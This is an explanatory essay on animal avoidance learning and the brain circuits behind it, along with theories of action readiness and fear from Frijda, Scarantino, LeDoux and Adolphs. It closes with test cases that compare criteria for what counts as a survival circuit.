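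The accumbens also receives signals about the value of safety, from the thalamus in Macdonald and colleagues' experiments and probably from dopamine neurons. A drop in avoidance after silencing the shell could therefore mean either that the rat has lost the pathway that produces crossing or that it no longer finds safety worth the effort.

### Freezing that hides avoidance

Silencing the shell made rats freeze more during the warning signal, but only in the box where they could cross to a second compartment. It had no effect on freezing after ordinary Pavlovian conditioning, or when avoidance-trained rats heard the signal in a chamber with no second compartment. These groups had only five to seven rats each, so the experiments could have missed a small effect. Still, the results suggest that the shell doesn't control freezing directly, and that rats fall back on freezing when they lose the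 ability to avoid.

Some rats hardly ever avoid, even after long training. When Choi and colleagues destroyed the central amygdala in rats that were still failing after three days, they immediately began to avoid. Lazaro-Munoz, LeDoux and Cain (2008), in *Performance of well-trained sidman active avoidance in rats is amygdala-independent*, did the same operation on the roughly 20% of their rats that were still not avoiding after ten sessions. These rats reached their best performance in the first session after surgery, although the researchers had expected them only to start learning once they stopped freezing. The rats had apparently already learned the response but had been freezing too much to perform it. Because a rat might learn quickly within a single session, crossings in the first few minutes would be better evidence of earlier learning.

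A longer warning before the shock can produce the same improvement without surgery. Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats*, suspected that the usual 15-second warning makes the shock seem so close that rats freeze. They gave groups of eight rats a warning of 15, 60 or 240 seconds. Every rat in the 240-second group avoided every shock from the third session to the tenth. By the end of training, these rats usually crossed within 15 seconds, so they had needed the extra time only while learning. Yoked partners crossed on fewer than one warning in five, so the avoiding rats were not just wandering into the other compartment.

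However, making the shock less certain did not have the same benefit. When rats with the 15-second warning were shocked on only half or a quarter of the trials in which they failed to cross, they avoided no better and did not freeze significantly less. Laughlin and colleagues suggest that any benefit may have been offset because the rats could learn less from the absence of a shock.

The central amygdala can prevent avoidance, but it can also help a threat to motivate it. Campese, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Lesions of lateral or central amygdala abolish aversive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in rats*, trained rats to avoid shocks and separately paired a tone with shock. Playing such a tone normally makes rats avoid more vigorously, even though it was never part of the avoidance task. Damage to either the lateral or the central amygdala abolished this effect. Kim, Farb and colleagues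 (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, also conclude that the effect depends on the central amygdala. This structure contains several types of neuron, and a lesion removes all of them, so different cells may be responsible for preventing avoidance and for promoting it.

### The prefrontal switch and its challenge

Most rats freeze less as they learn to avoid, which suggests that something suppresses the freezing pathway. In 2013 LeDoux's laboratory proposed that the infralimbic cortex, a small area at the front of the rat's brain, does this by inhibiting the central amygdala.

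Eight rats with infralimbic damage froze more and avoided less than eight controls over five days of training. Damage to the neighbouring prelimbic cortex changed neither response. On the first day, seven rats with central amygdala damage froze less and avoided more than controls. Central amygdala neurons were more active in rats without a working infralimbic cortex, as the proposal predicts.

Silencing the infralimbic cortex with muscimol gave similar results. Silencing it before the first session reduced avoidance across the five days of training, whereas silencing it before the fifth session reduced avoidance only that day. The treated rats took longer to escape shocks once they began, so the longer shocks might have caused their freezing. To rule this out, the researchers silenced the area in seven rats before a session without shocks, and these rats also froze more and avoided less than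 controls. In another experiment, rats that had learned to avoid heard the warning signal in a chamber where they couldn't cross. Those with a silenced infralimbic cortex froze more than controls. Learning to control the shock had apparently reduced freezing even in places where the rat had no control.

One result suggests that the central amygdala opposes avoidance in some way besides producing freezing. After the first training session, the researchers injected the central amygdala of rats with a drug that prevents neurons from making the proteins needed for lasting memories. The next day, these rats avoided more than controls but froze just as much.

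Sajid, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos (2026), in *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions*, challenge the assumption that the prefrontal cortex controls avoidance. They trained mice to cross when they heard one tone, then added a second tone that signaled them to stay put. During these tasks they recorded inhibitory neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the prelimbic and infralimbic areas, and in the visual cortex for comparison. Much of the activity that seemed related to the task reflected movement, and it also appeared in the visual cortex. After the researchers accounted for movement, the prefrontal neurons carried little information about the simple crossing task, though some did distinguish between situations in the harder task, where the mouse had to choose between crossing and staying.

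Sajid and colleagues used light to silence prefrontal neurons in mice, either by suppressing them directly or by exciting inhibitory neurons that suppress their neighbours. Neither method had much effect on learning or performance, so the mice hardly needed the prefrontal activity. Silencing the visual cortex had a similarly small effect.

LeDoux's laboratory also found that rats can learn to avoid without the prelimbic cortex, so the conflict is mainly about the infralimbic cortex. The results may differ because one group used rats and the other mice, or because the methods act for different lengths of time. Light usually silences neurons for seconds at a time, whereas muscimol lasts through a session and a lesion is permanent. The amount of freezing may matter most. If the infralimbic cortex helps avoidance by restraining freezing, silencing it should have little effect on avoidance in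 animals that hardly freeze. Silencing it in mice given a very short warning signal, and measuring both freezing and crossing, would test this.

Silencing a whole area can also remove two influences that cancel each other out. In 2020 Maria Diehl and colleagues studied rats that could avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform away from food. Exciting the connections from the prelimbic cortex to the ventral striatum reduced avoidance, while exciting those from the prelimbic cortex to the amygdala increased it. An experimenter who silenced the entire prelimbic cortex might therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that it plays no part in avoidance. Diehl's rats also had to choose between safety and food, unlike rats that avoid a shock by crossing a box. The prefrontal cortex may contribute more when avoiding harm means giving something up.

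### Avoidance without the amygdala

With enough practice, rats can avoid shocks without the brain structures they needed for learning to do so. Lazaro-Munoz and colleagues gave rats 15 daily sessions of the avoidance task without a warning signal, then damaged the lateral, basal or central amygdala. Rats that had been avoiding well continued to do so, whichever part was damaged. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that a well-practised response becomes a habit and no longer depends on the amygdala's assessment of the threat.

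The result fits their prediction, but it doesn't prove that the response was a habit. According to *Conditioned suppression and freezing as measures of aversive Pavlovian conditioning*, extra training also makes conditioned freezing less vulnerable to amygdala damage. Freezing is not an instrumental response, so it can't have become a habit. More likely, extra training strengthens parallel pathways, and the same could be true of avoidance. Outcome devaluation is still needed to show that a rat is avoiding out of habit. Sears and colleagues' silencing of the striatum is more informative because they combined it with devaluation.

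Overtraining also shows why researchers should say at what stage of training they intervened. Amygdala lesions affect avoidance in less practised rats but not in well-practised ones, so anyone who studied only well-practised rats would miss the amygdala's role.

### Shared detectors and competing responses

A reaction and an action can share one threat detector, and they can compete for control of the same body. Both conclusions apply to any system with more than one protective response, whether or not it has an amygdala.

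If two responses share a detector, an intervention may abolish both even though they are of different kinds. In *Intra-Amygdala Muscimol Injections Impair Freezing and Place Avoidance in Aversive Contextual Conditioning*, rats that had received shocks in one compartment froze there, and they tended to leave when they could enter another compartment for the first time. With the amygdala silenced during the test, they did neither. The paper concludes that neither freezing nor leaving was itself the conditioned response. What the rats had learned was presumably that the place was dangerous, and both behaviours depended on it. (Whether a shared detector puts both responses in one survival circuit depends on how much the definition requires.)

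If silencing a large area stops both freezing and avoidance, it might have disabled two separate mechanisms that lie close together. Losing both responses after damage confined to the lateral amygdala is better evidence of a shared detector, because the routes from there to freezing and avoidance are still intact. Even then, the experimenter needs to check that the animal can still perform both responses when something else prompts them.

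Competition between freezing and avoidance creates a different problem, because an intervention can improve a response without affecting the mechanism that produces it. Removing the central amygdala helped poor avoiders, but this does not show that the central amygdala stored a command not to cross. Measuring freezing and avoidance in the same animals makes this mistake less likely. If freezing falls as avoidance rises, competition is a plausible explanation. In that case, changing the task to reduce freezing should also improve avoidance, as the 240-second warning did.

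Memory of a place may also compete with avoidance, as freezing can. Rats with hippocampal damage often learn the crossing response faster than intact rats, and the traditional explanation is that they are worse at remembering places. On each trial, an intact rat has to return to the side where it may recently have been shocked, and on this account its memory of that place holds it back. Wang, Bast and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampus and Two-Way Active Avoidance Conditioning*, compared permanent damage to the hippocampus with temporary silencing and found contrasting effects on avoidance. After permanent damage, other brain areas have time to adjust and may take over some of the lost functions. Temporary silencing leaves little time for this, but it can suddenly disrupt distant areas that normally receive signals from the silenced one. An unexpected result from one method is therefore worth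 checking with the other before assigning the response to a part of the brain.

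## Frijda's action readiness and how to recognise it

Outcome devaluation and brain lesions test one response at a time, such as pressing a lever or crossing a box. The Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda was more interested in what different responses to the same event have in common. A frightened person may run from a danger, hide behind something or throw an obstacle in its path, as Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld point out in *Impulsive action* (2014). Frijda proposed that all three can come from a single state, action readiness, in which a person or animal is ready to change its relation to something and can do so in many ways.

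Frijda's idea of action readiness grew out of a homemade experiment. In *Nico Frijda* (2014), an interview with the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, Frijda recalls filming a fellow student's face in about 1948 while he gave her strawberries, complimented her or set off a firecracker. People who watched the films described what she was doing, such as pulling back or taking an interest, and hardly ever named an emotion. Frijda concluded that a face mainly shows how someone is relating to an event.

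### From an event to a state of readiness

Suppose a woman walks through a gate into a yard and meets a growling dog. In Frijda's account, she first appraises what the dog might do to her and what she can do about it. This takes a fraction of a second and usually needs no conscious thought. The dog matters to her because it affects a *concern*, Frijda's term for anything an individual cares about, in this case not getting bitten. The concern gives her a motive to put distance or a barrier between herself and the dog, and without it she would have no motive and no readiness to act.

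Readiness is the preparation that follows. Frijda and colleagues describe it as activity in the brain and body too weak to produce movement but which makes suitable movements easier to start. Her surroundings help select one of these movements. The open gate is an obvious way out, so she backs towards it. She needs no plan or conscious goal, because the dog and the gate are right there and she can adjust her movements to them as she goes.

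Then the gate swings shut and locks. She gets behind a bench, and when the dog comes round it, she climbs onto a wall. Her movements have changed twice, but all of them have served to keep the dog away from her.

A reflex is much less adaptable. If the dog's first bark made her startle, she would have startled the same way whether the gate was open or locked. Frijda also thought that readiness, unlike a reflex, must be something a person can hold back. In his 1986 book *The Emotions* he wrote that "action readiness only exists to the extent that inhibition can block action execution", a line Scarantino quotes in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*.

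Fixed reactions are harder to separate from readiness, because an animal can switch from one to another and still be protecting itself. Mice, for example, freeze instead of fleeing when their shelter is closed. But freezing and flight come from a short list of patterns the species already has, whereas climbing a wall because the bench didn't work is a solution to one particular obstacle.

Instrumental avoidance depends on a history of reinforcement, which the woman may lack. She learned to climb at some point, but climbing may never have saved her from anything. Frijda and colleagues think people often adapt skills in this way. One of their examples is someone in a street riot who notices a bicycle and throws it at a police van.

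The climb resembles LeDoux and Daw's example of the person on the riverbank who swims, which they class as a deliberative action. Frijda and colleagues insist that impulsive actions come from neither deliberate pursuit of a goal nor habit. But they also hold that the brain anticipates a movement's effects, so the response could still be goal-directed in LeDoux and Daw's sense without deliberation. The disagreement is partly about words. Readiness is a state, not a seventh kind of response, so the same readiness could underlie a fixed reaction at one moment and a goal-directed action at the next.

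How widespread action readiness is among animals depends on how directed it must be. In a paper published posthumously in 2016, Frijda held that all animals prepare for movement, and that more recently evolved ones, such as birds and mammals, also prepare for directed action. An animal that tenses before it moves may therefore not be ready in the way the woman is.

### Control precedence

According to Frijda, action readiness is emotional when it has control precedence, the power to take over behaviour and attention. He wrote in 1986 that tendencies with this power "clamor for attention and for execution". Many other tendencies rarely disrupt anything, such as Scarantino's example of his own tendency to order spicy food in Thai restaurants.

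Control precedence has three main signs. The state interrupts whatever else the person is doing, it persists until the person reaches the aim, and the person resumes the effort after an obstacle or interruption. If the woman was on the phone, she stops mid-sentence. If a neighbour's shout distracts her, she soon goes back to looking for a way out. Her attention also narrows, so she may overlook things unrelated to the dog.

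These signs vary in degree. In Scarantino's example, fear of a possibly hostile audience before a talk draws attention but, unlike fear of a charging tiger, leaves room for other things. Frijda and colleagues cite evidence that when people rate a past emotional episode, their combined ratings for features such as persistence correlate with how intense they say the emotion was.

The computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon had made a related proposal in 1967. Any system that pursues several goals, including a computer, must be able to detect an urgent need and drop what it is doing. Simon called this an interrupt system and linked it closely to emotional behaviour. Frijda's account adds persistence and the search for a way to achieve the aim.

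In *The Motivational Theory of Emotions* (2014), Scarantino uses a thought experiment to show why an aim is not enough. Two men at a circus discover that a tiger has escaped. Both believe it is dangerous and want to get away. One, a soldier trained not to become afraid, remembers where the nearest exit is and picks up a small child on the way. When he finds the exit locked, he stands still, because a documentary he once saw recommended doing so. The other man forgets the exit he has just used, tramples the child and runs to an exit further away, which is also locked. He remembers the same documentary but can't make himself stand still, and climbs a small tree well within the tiger's reach.

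Both men keep their aim when their first plan fails, but only the second shows control precedence. The story is invented, so it clarifies the concept but doesn't show how often frightened people behave like this. A calm person can also find another way out, which is a problem for anyone testing for readiness.

### Checking for readiness

The most useful check is to block the usual response and see whether the subject produces another that serves the same aim. The judge should state the aim beforehand, because almost any movement can look purposeful afterwards. The first substitute is the most informative, since an animal that tries one thing after another until something works may be learning by trial and error. Varying the obstacle also helps. If the woman climbs the wall when the dog can get round the bench, but stays behind the bench when a chain holds the dog back, her choice depends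 on what will keep the dog away.

Failing to find a substitute action is weak evidence that a person or animal is unconcerned about the danger. Frijda and colleagues describe a badminton novice who faces a well-disguised shot and stands still, with no impulse to act, because the novice sees nothing to do. A skilled player reacts at once. The check is therefore fair only if the person or animal has the skills to get round the obstacle.

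A competing task can help to distinguish the frightened man from the soldier. The judge gives the person something else to do and sees whether the threat makes them drop it. The task should not make the person less safe, or dropping it would simply be sensible. Remembering the nearest exit is a good example, because it would help them escape.

To recognise action readiness, a judge has to look past the first second or so and see whether the person goes back to avoiding the threat after a distraction. Interruption alone is not enough evidence, since a loud noise can also make someone stop work for a moment. Scarantino argues that reflexes have the highest control precedence, although no action tendency comes before them.

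Kamin, Brimer and Black measured rats' fear by how much a warning signal reduced their lever-pressing, which is something like a competing task. But a freezing rat can't press a lever, so a drop in pressing may only mean that one fixed reaction prevented it. Evidence that the rat was also looking for a way out would make action readiness more plausible.

In a third check, the judge removes the stimulus without removing the danger. If the dog disappears behind a shed, the woman should keep watching for it and looking for a way out. If its owner then locks it indoors, her readiness should fade. Comparing her behaviour in these two situations is better than waiting to see whether she calms down, because a racing heart can take time to slow regardless of what she is ready to do. Readiness can also last longer than it should. Frijda and colleagues mention people who go on reproaching someone who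 has already apologised.

All three checks can miss readiness when a second motive opposes the first. Frijda and colleagues note that an animal with reasons both to approach and to avoid something may stop halfway, and that shame can keep a frightened person from running. If the woman stands her ground because friends are watching, she may still be ready to flee. A judge could check this by repeating the test when her friends are away.

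### The charge of circularity

If the only evidence that the woman is ready to avoid the dog is that she avoids it, her readiness doesn't explain why she avoids it. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner similarly complained that emotions in general are "fictional causes" of behaviour. Frijda and colleagues acknowledge that observers infer a motive from seeing several actions with the same effect, so the objection is hard to ignore.

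A defender can reply that we infer action readiness from some behaviour and use it to predict other behaviour. Someone who sees the woman back away and infers that she wants to keep the dog at a distance can predict what she will do when the gate locks. Biologists inferred genes from their effects in much the same way, which is why the psychologist Robert Plutchik compared emotions to genes.

The reply works only if the prediction can fail. Scarantino himself says that a frightened person might run, freeze, shut a door, make a phone call or do nothing. He accepts that such theories must specify which behaviour would count against a given tendency, and that this depends on the context. He observes that people afraid of a tiger don't nap or pet it, but this rules out very few behaviours.

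He makes a sharper prediction by asking what fear aims at. If its aim were to end the unpleasant state of being afraid, a calming pill would do as well as an escape route, yet people facing a tiger try to get away from it. This also counts against Mowrer's idea that animals avoid things to reduce fear. But people take pills before giving speeches. Scarantino says they act because they expect to be afraid, not out of fear itself. That explanation seems less convincing for someone who is already panicking. An experiment that offered a choice between feeling safer and being safer would be better evidence than either example.

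Measures that don't depend on the behaviour in question would also help. In *Emotion, cognitive structure and action tendency* (1987), Frijda asked people to remember or imagine feeling each of 30 emotions and to rate each one for 16 kinds of action readiness. The participants agreed closely about which kinds went with which emotions, and particular kinds also went with particular appraisals. Fontaine and Scherer, in *Emotion is for doing*, later built a set of action tendencies based on Frijda's theory into a measuring instrument. The main dimension they found ran from defensive tendencies to appetitive ones, which involve seeking something out.

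These ratings may reflect what people think words like "fear" mean more than what happens when they are afraid. Frijda and colleagues also cite changes in motor cortex excitability, which researchers can measure before a person moves. These changes are better evidence of preparation than the ratings are, but they can't show what the preparation is for. The blocked response is still the best evidence of an aim, especially in animals, which can't report their urges.

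### Whether emotions cause actions

William James argued in 1884 against the common-sense view that we run because we are afraid. On his view, the sight of the dog makes the woman tremble and run, and her fear is the feeling of those changes as they happen, so it comes too late to cause the running.

Scarantino replies that this follows only if emotions are feelings. A state of readiness exists before the movement, so it can help cause the movement. James also thought that the sight of something frightening triggers the movement much as a reflex would. That may explain why someone jumps clear of a falling branch, but not why the woman tried the gate, then the bench, then the wall.

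A more recent argument starts from how much emotions vary. In the psychologist Paul Ekman's influential theory, each basic emotion automatically causes its own set of facial, bodily and behavioural changes. Critics such as Lisa Feldman Barrett point out that researchers have not found these sets. One frightened person screams and runs while another goes quiet, and their heart rates may differ too. The critics conclude that no single fear mechanism causes the changes.

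Scarantino agrees that the packages don't exist but rejects the conclusion. If fear causes a tendency to seek safety, we should expect frightened people to behave differently in different circumstances. A cause can make its effects more likely without guaranteeing them, as smoking does with lung cancer.

This shows that variation is compatible with a common cause, but finding variation gives little support to a theory that allows for so much of it. Scarantino's version also predicts that the changes should go together more closely when an emotion is intense. If very frightened people varied as much as mildly frightened ones in similar situations, that would count against his version.

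### Scarantino and LeDoux on the word "fear"

Scarantino (2018), in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, finds that his theory and LeDoux's both include an evolved mechanism that detects a danger and prepares the body to deal with it. In both theories, the mechanism can operate without any feeling, and other parts of the brain adapt the response to the circumstances. Scarantino calls the mechanism "basic fear", while LeDoux calls it a defensive survival circuit and keeps "fear" for the conscious feeling.

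LeDoux has several reasons for this. He used to distinguish implicit emotions, which motivate behaviour, from explicit ones, which people feel, but he stopped because readers kept confusing the two. Although he had stressed that the amygdala works nonconsciously, journalists and scientists often credited him with showing how it produces feelings of fear.

The feeling of fear also doesn't always occur with the same active circuit. In LeDoux's examples, someone afraid of a bear has an active defence circuit, someone afraid of freezing to death has an active temperature circuit, and someone afraid that a certain politician will win an election may have no active survival circuit. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), LeDoux argues that people inherited the defensive circuit from their animal ancestors, whereas thinking processes in the cortex produce fear.

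LeDoux's third reason is that symptoms arising from conscious processes may have different causes from those arising from nonconscious ones, and may need different treatments. A drug that makes a rat freeze less, for instance, might leave a patient feeling just as anxious.

Scarantino has three replies. The first is that everyday speech uses emotion words for motives as well as feelings, as in "Tom shot the bear because he was afraid". The second is that scientists needn't follow everyday speech. Astronomers, for example, stopped calling Pluto a planet even though this confused the public. The third is that LeDoux's usage could cause new misunderstandings, because many emotion researchers already separate emotions from feelings. If they read that fear depends on the cortex, they may think LeDoux places the mechanisms of defence there.

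The clinical argument is a good reason to have two terms, but it doesn't settle which of them should include the word "fear". Scarantino also has two terms, "basic fear" and "the feeling of fear". LeDoux's worry about confusion is more persuasive, because such confusion affected his own work and a reader could easily overlook the "basic" in "basic fear".

Frijda's own position lies somewhere between theirs. He told Scarantino that he did "not exactly" hold that emotions are action tendencies. He considered readiness one major component of an emotion, alongside others such as feelings and bodily changes. In *Basic Emotions or Ur-Emotions?* (2011), he and W. Gerrod Parrott went further and argued that states of readiness are universal and biologically based but are not emotions.

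LeDoux's description of an active survival circuit sounds a lot like control precedence. In 2012 LeDoux wrote that "specific kinds of responses rise in priority, other activities are inhibited", and that attention turns to whatever is relevant. He calls the result a global organismic state. He also expects useful memories to come to mind in this state and relevant learned responses to become easier to produce. LeDoux doesn't use Frijda's vocabulary to describe it, and the connection between the two theories is Scarantino's, so the resemblance doesn't show that LeDoux took the idea from Frijda.

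Scarantino also notes a more important difference than the choice of words. In his theory the state drives behaviour, while LeDoux is more tentative about whether it has any effect on what the animal does. The blocked-response check can't show which view is right. When the woman gives up on the gate and gets behind the bench, her state of readiness may be guiding the change, or a circuit may be producing both the state and each movement, without the state causing the movements.

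## Deciding which layers a survival circuit requires

LeDoux has described survival circuits several times since 2012, and some of his descriptions include more than others. The fullest runs from detecting a challenge to learning new ways to deal with it. A shorter one mentions only detection, defensive behaviour and the bodily changes that support it. Whether startle, freezing or learned avoidance is evidence of a survival circuit depends partly on which description we use.

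### LeDoux's descriptions from 2012 to 2022

In 2012 LeDoux wrote that a key component of any survival circuit is a mechanism that detects the circuit's own kind of trigger. The defence circuit should respond to a predator but not to food or a potential mate. The mechanism can rely on simple cues. A rat, for example, can recognise a cat or a fox from particular chemicals in its odour. Rats also acquire new triggers, such as a tone that has preceded shocks, through Pavlovian conditioning.

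When the mechanism detects a trigger, the circuit starts built-in responses that suit the challenge. It also makes the animal more likely to learn and perform actions that could help, although in a familiar situation a habit may replace them. Finally, it raises arousal. In response to danger, the central amygdala prompts neurons to release chemicals such as noradrenaline and dopamine across much of the brain, and glands to release hormones such as adrenaline and cortisol. The brain chemicals make the senses and the circuit more responsive, so a threat that stays in view can keep the circuit active. The hormones act more slowly and can prolong the state.

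The built-in response isn't always immediate. A threatened rat can freeze on the spot, but a hungry rat has to find food before it can eat. Until then, according to LeDoux, the feeding circuit mainly changes how the brain processes information, in ways that help the rat reach food.

In 2018 LeDoux and Daw attributed defensive behavior to two states. The first, the state of the defensive survival circuit, controls freezing and the bodily changes that support it. It also triggers the second, the global organismic state, a wider arousal of the brain and body that invigorates and directs actions the animal has learned from their outcomes.

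In a 2022 article summarising the argument of his 2019 book, *The Deep History of Ourselves*, LeDoux described a circuit that detects threats and sets off defensive behaviour and the bodily changes that support it. This description leaves out learned action. He was probably abbreviating rather than changing his mind, because he still presents arousal in the brain as an effect of the circuit in the same article.

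### Learned action as a consequence of the circuit

All these descriptions are compatible with treating learned action as an effect of a survival circuit rather than a part of it. In the 2012 version, a tone that has preceded shocks affects learned actions through connections from the defence circuit to separate systems for motivation and reinforcement. The motivation system includes the nucleus accumbens, which also helps animals pursue food. In *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022), who include LeDoux, make a related distinction between freezing and flight, which are reactions that a threat elicits, and avoidance, which is behaviour that it motivates.

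Another reason to leave out learned action is that untrained animals have survival circuits too. A rat that freezes the first time it smells a fox has an active defence circuit on any of LeDoux's descriptions, though it hasn't yet learned to avoid anything.

However, the boundary between the circuit and the motivation system may not be sharp. LeDoux argued in 2012 that motivation is partly specific to each circuit. A hungry rat presses a lever for food more when it hears a signal for food. A signal for water has a weaker effect, and a signal for shock makes the rat press less. Pleasant and unpleasant things also activate different cells in the accumbens. If some of those cells served only defence, they could arguably be included in the defence circuit. LeDoux listed this as a question for future research.

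A mechanism can serve its function by getting other systems to act, as the feeding circuit does when it makes a hungry rat look for food. This answers another possible objection, that because LeDoux identifies circuits by their function, a definition without learned action seems to omit the protection a trained rat gets by crossing the box.

Learned action can still be evidence of a survival circuit, because such a circuit can cause it. The evidence is weaker if a habit or someone's advice could have produced the same action. An animal that does nothing may have the circuit but not have learned what to do.

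### Four possible requirements

A judge who wants a minimum requirement for a survival circuit has at least four to choose from.

The least demanding requirement is a **matched response**, in which something in the animal detects a particular kind of challenge and produces a suitable response, whether built in or learned. LeDoux's 2022 wording comes close to this. So does the review *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, which describes survival circuits as a broad category of neural systems for detecting and responding to challenges. LeDoux attributes defensive survival circuits to flies, which have known circuits for freezing. Bacteria also move away from harmful chemicals, but he reserves the term for nervous systems, which bacteria lack.

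**Reprioritising** is a stricter requirement. The response must be built in, and detecting the challenge must also change the priority of other things the animal could be doing or attending to. The main support for this requirement is LeDoux's 2012 article, which describes how a threat suppresses eating, drinking and mating while the animal deals with the danger. The priorities can change back before the danger has passed, since an animal that stays in hiding eventually has to weigh the risk of a predator against the risk of starving. The 2018 account also fits this requirement, because it describes the circuit as triggering a general state of arousal.

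A judge could instead require Frijda's **action readiness**, a state that has control precedence and can produce different actions towards the same aim. This resembles LeDoux's global organismic state. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that Frijda and Parrott attribute "ur-emotions" to animals as well as people. These combine an appraisal, an attitude towards something and a readiness to act. Scarantino gives the most direct support for this requirement by likening survival circuits to his own prioritised action tendencies. But in LeDoux's account the circuit sets off the organismic state, so the requirement also makes an effect of the circuit a condition for having one.

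The last candidate is **learned avoidance**, meaning that reinforcement has taught the animal to prevent the harm. In his 2012 article, LeDoux says only that a survival circuit makes such learning more likely, not that the circuit requires it. A judge might still prefer this criterion because a yoked comparison can test it and because it rules out animals that only react.

### Adolphs's criteria for emotion states

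The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs faces a similar problem in deciding which animals have emotions. He treats an emotion as an internal state that explains behaviour, and leaves open whether the animal feels anything. In *Viewpoints* (Mobbs, 2019), a discussion among fear researchers, he lists persistence, scalability, generalisability and learning as properties that distinguish emotion states from reflexes and fixed patterns.

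The Simons Foundation's *Rediscovering Emotion in the Brain* (2018) explains persistence as a state lasting for some time, and scalability as its being able to vary in intensity. Generalisability means that many different stimuli can produce the state and that it can produce many different behaviours. Adolphs and Andler (2018) call this a "fan-in, fan-out" architecture in *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings*. A bear or a person with a gun can make someone afraid, and the frightened person may hide or run, whereas a tap below the kneecap just makes the leg kick. Learning means that experience can change how the state works, for instance by giving it new triggers.

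Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, adds that emotions inherit two other features from reflexes: valence, the tendency to approach or withdraw, and priority over other behaviour. If every reflex has priority, then priority can't distinguish a survival circuit from a reflex. The reprioritising requirement therefore has to concern effects on other processes, not just the response's own priority.

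Adolphs also calls reflexes all-or-none, whereas LeDoux and Daw describe them as typically graded, and they are right about startle. Scalability is more useful if it means the behaviour changes in kind as the state intensifies. Adolphs's own example is fear that grows from anxiety into panic, with different behaviour at each stage. A startle only gets bigger, while a mouse may switch from freezing to flight.

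The four properties don't always occur together. According to Adolphs, birds' courtship displays are persistent and involve complex sequences of movement, but they tend to be all-or-none and depend on specific stimuli. Zebrafish larvae hunt in a coordinated and persistent way, but rather rigid visual cues trigger the hunting. Adolphs expects researchers to find many such intermediate cases, and suspects that the line between them and true emotions may be partly a matter of convention. Adolphs and Andler likewise expect an emotion to have most of the features on their list, but not necessarily all.

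These criteria are useful for measuring how far a response goes beyond a reflex, but they can't directly define a survival circuit. Adolphs excludes hunger and thirst from the emotions because they are not about something in the environment, while LeDoux's list of survival circuits includes those for nutrition and fluid balance.

A change in priorities matters more if it outlasts its trigger, so persistence is particularly helpful. According to Adolphs, neurons can produce it by keeping one another active through feedback loops or by releasing slow-acting chemicals such as neuropeptides. Similarly, in LeDoux's 2012 account, arousal feeds back into the circuit and hormones prolong the state.

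### Five test cases

Applying the four requirements to the same five cases shows where they disagree:

- A loud noise makes a rat startle, and the rat then carries on eating.
- A rat freezes when it hears a tone that has preceded shocks.
- A rat with damage to its central amygdala avoids shocks by crossing the box but can't freeze at the tone.
- An overtrained rat crosses out of habit.
- A driver who has never been in a crash buckles a seatbelt calmly while talking to a passenger.

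The verdicts below concern the mechanism behind each response. A startled rat has a defence circuit in its brain, but the verdict on startle depends on whether the mechanism that startled the rat is itself a defence circuit.

| Case | Matched response | Reprioritising | Action readiness | Learned avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startle alone | Yes | Disputed, probably not | No | No |
| Freezing rat | Yes | Yes | Disputed, needs a test | No |
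| Rat that avoids but can't freeze | Yes | Disputed, needs a test | Disputed, needs a test | Yes |
| Overtrained avoider | Disputed, probably yes | Disputed, probably not | Disputed, probably not | Yes |
| Calm driver | Disputed, probably not | No | No | Disputed, depends on how the driver learned |

Startle has a matched response, because LeDoux includes loud noise among the innate threats for rodents, and stiffening the neck and back is a suitable response to an attack. Whether startle changes the animal's priorities is disputed. It briefly interrupts eating, and some would count any interruption as a change of priorities. But this rat goes straight back to its food, which suggests that the noise did not change the importance of eating. If the rat had stopped eating and started watching the room, the noise would probably have activated more than the startle pathway. Adolphs also excludes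 startle from the emotions, because he considers it insufficiently differentiated.

**Freezing.** The tone suppresses feeding and raises arousal as well as making the rat freeze, so this case meets the reprioritising requirement. It fails the learned avoidance requirement because the rat has learned what the tone predicts but not how to avoid it. It is harder to judge whether the rat is in a state of action readiness. LeDoux notes that freezing mainly occurs in confined spaces from which the animal can't escape, so a rat in a closed box may have had no chance to do anything else. If an experimenter opened an exit and the rat ran out, that would be some evidence of readiness, but the rat could also have switched from one fixed reaction to another. Getting past an unfamiliar obstacle to reach the exit would be better evidence.

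**Avoidance without freezing.** This rat still detects the threat, and crossing is a suitable response. But the reprioritising requirement also includes a built-in response, and the rat no longer freezes at the tone. The damage may have removed other effects too. According to LeDoux's 2012 article, the central amygdala helps suppress feeding during a threat, and its outputs activate the neurons that raise arousal.

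Even so, the rat may have kept other built-in defences. The smell of a predator reaches the midbrain by a different route, through the medial amygdala and the hypothalamus, so an experimenter could expose the rat to this smell to see which defences remain. The experimenter could also offer the rat food during the warning tone. If the rat ate normally until it crossed, the tone would seem to have little effect on its other priorities. To test for action readiness, the experimenter would have to block the doorway and see whether the rat tried something else.

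**Overtrained avoidance.** The tone triggers a protective response, but the rat's habit may depend on detecting the tone rather than danger. Well-practised rats can keep avoiding shocks after amygdala damage, which supports this possibility. On a strict reading, then, nothing in the habit detects a threat. The table gives a tentative yes because many innate detectors also respond only to a reliable sign of danger. The chemicals in a fox's odour, for example, are not dangerous in themselves.

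There is less sign of reprioritising. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues describe findings that an animal's heart rate rises early in avoidance training and returns to normal once the animal avoids reliably. This fits Kamin, Brimer and Black's evidence that a warning signal interferes less with lever-pressing after long practice. But heart rate alone is a poor measure. Adolphs associates active defence with a faster heartbeat and freezing with a slower one, so a normal rate doesn't prove the defence circuit is inactive.

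Solomon's dogs became frightened again when they could no longer jump, so overtraining probably leaves the defence circuit intact but mostly inactive. An overtrained rat might also look for another way out if the doorway were closed. This search would be evidence of readiness after the habit had failed, but not evidence that readiness had been producing the habit.

A calm driver who fastens a seatbelt is taking a good precaution against a crash, but has detected a car seat, not an approaching crash. If the risk that always comes with getting into a car were enough, almost any everyday precaution would involve a survival circuit.

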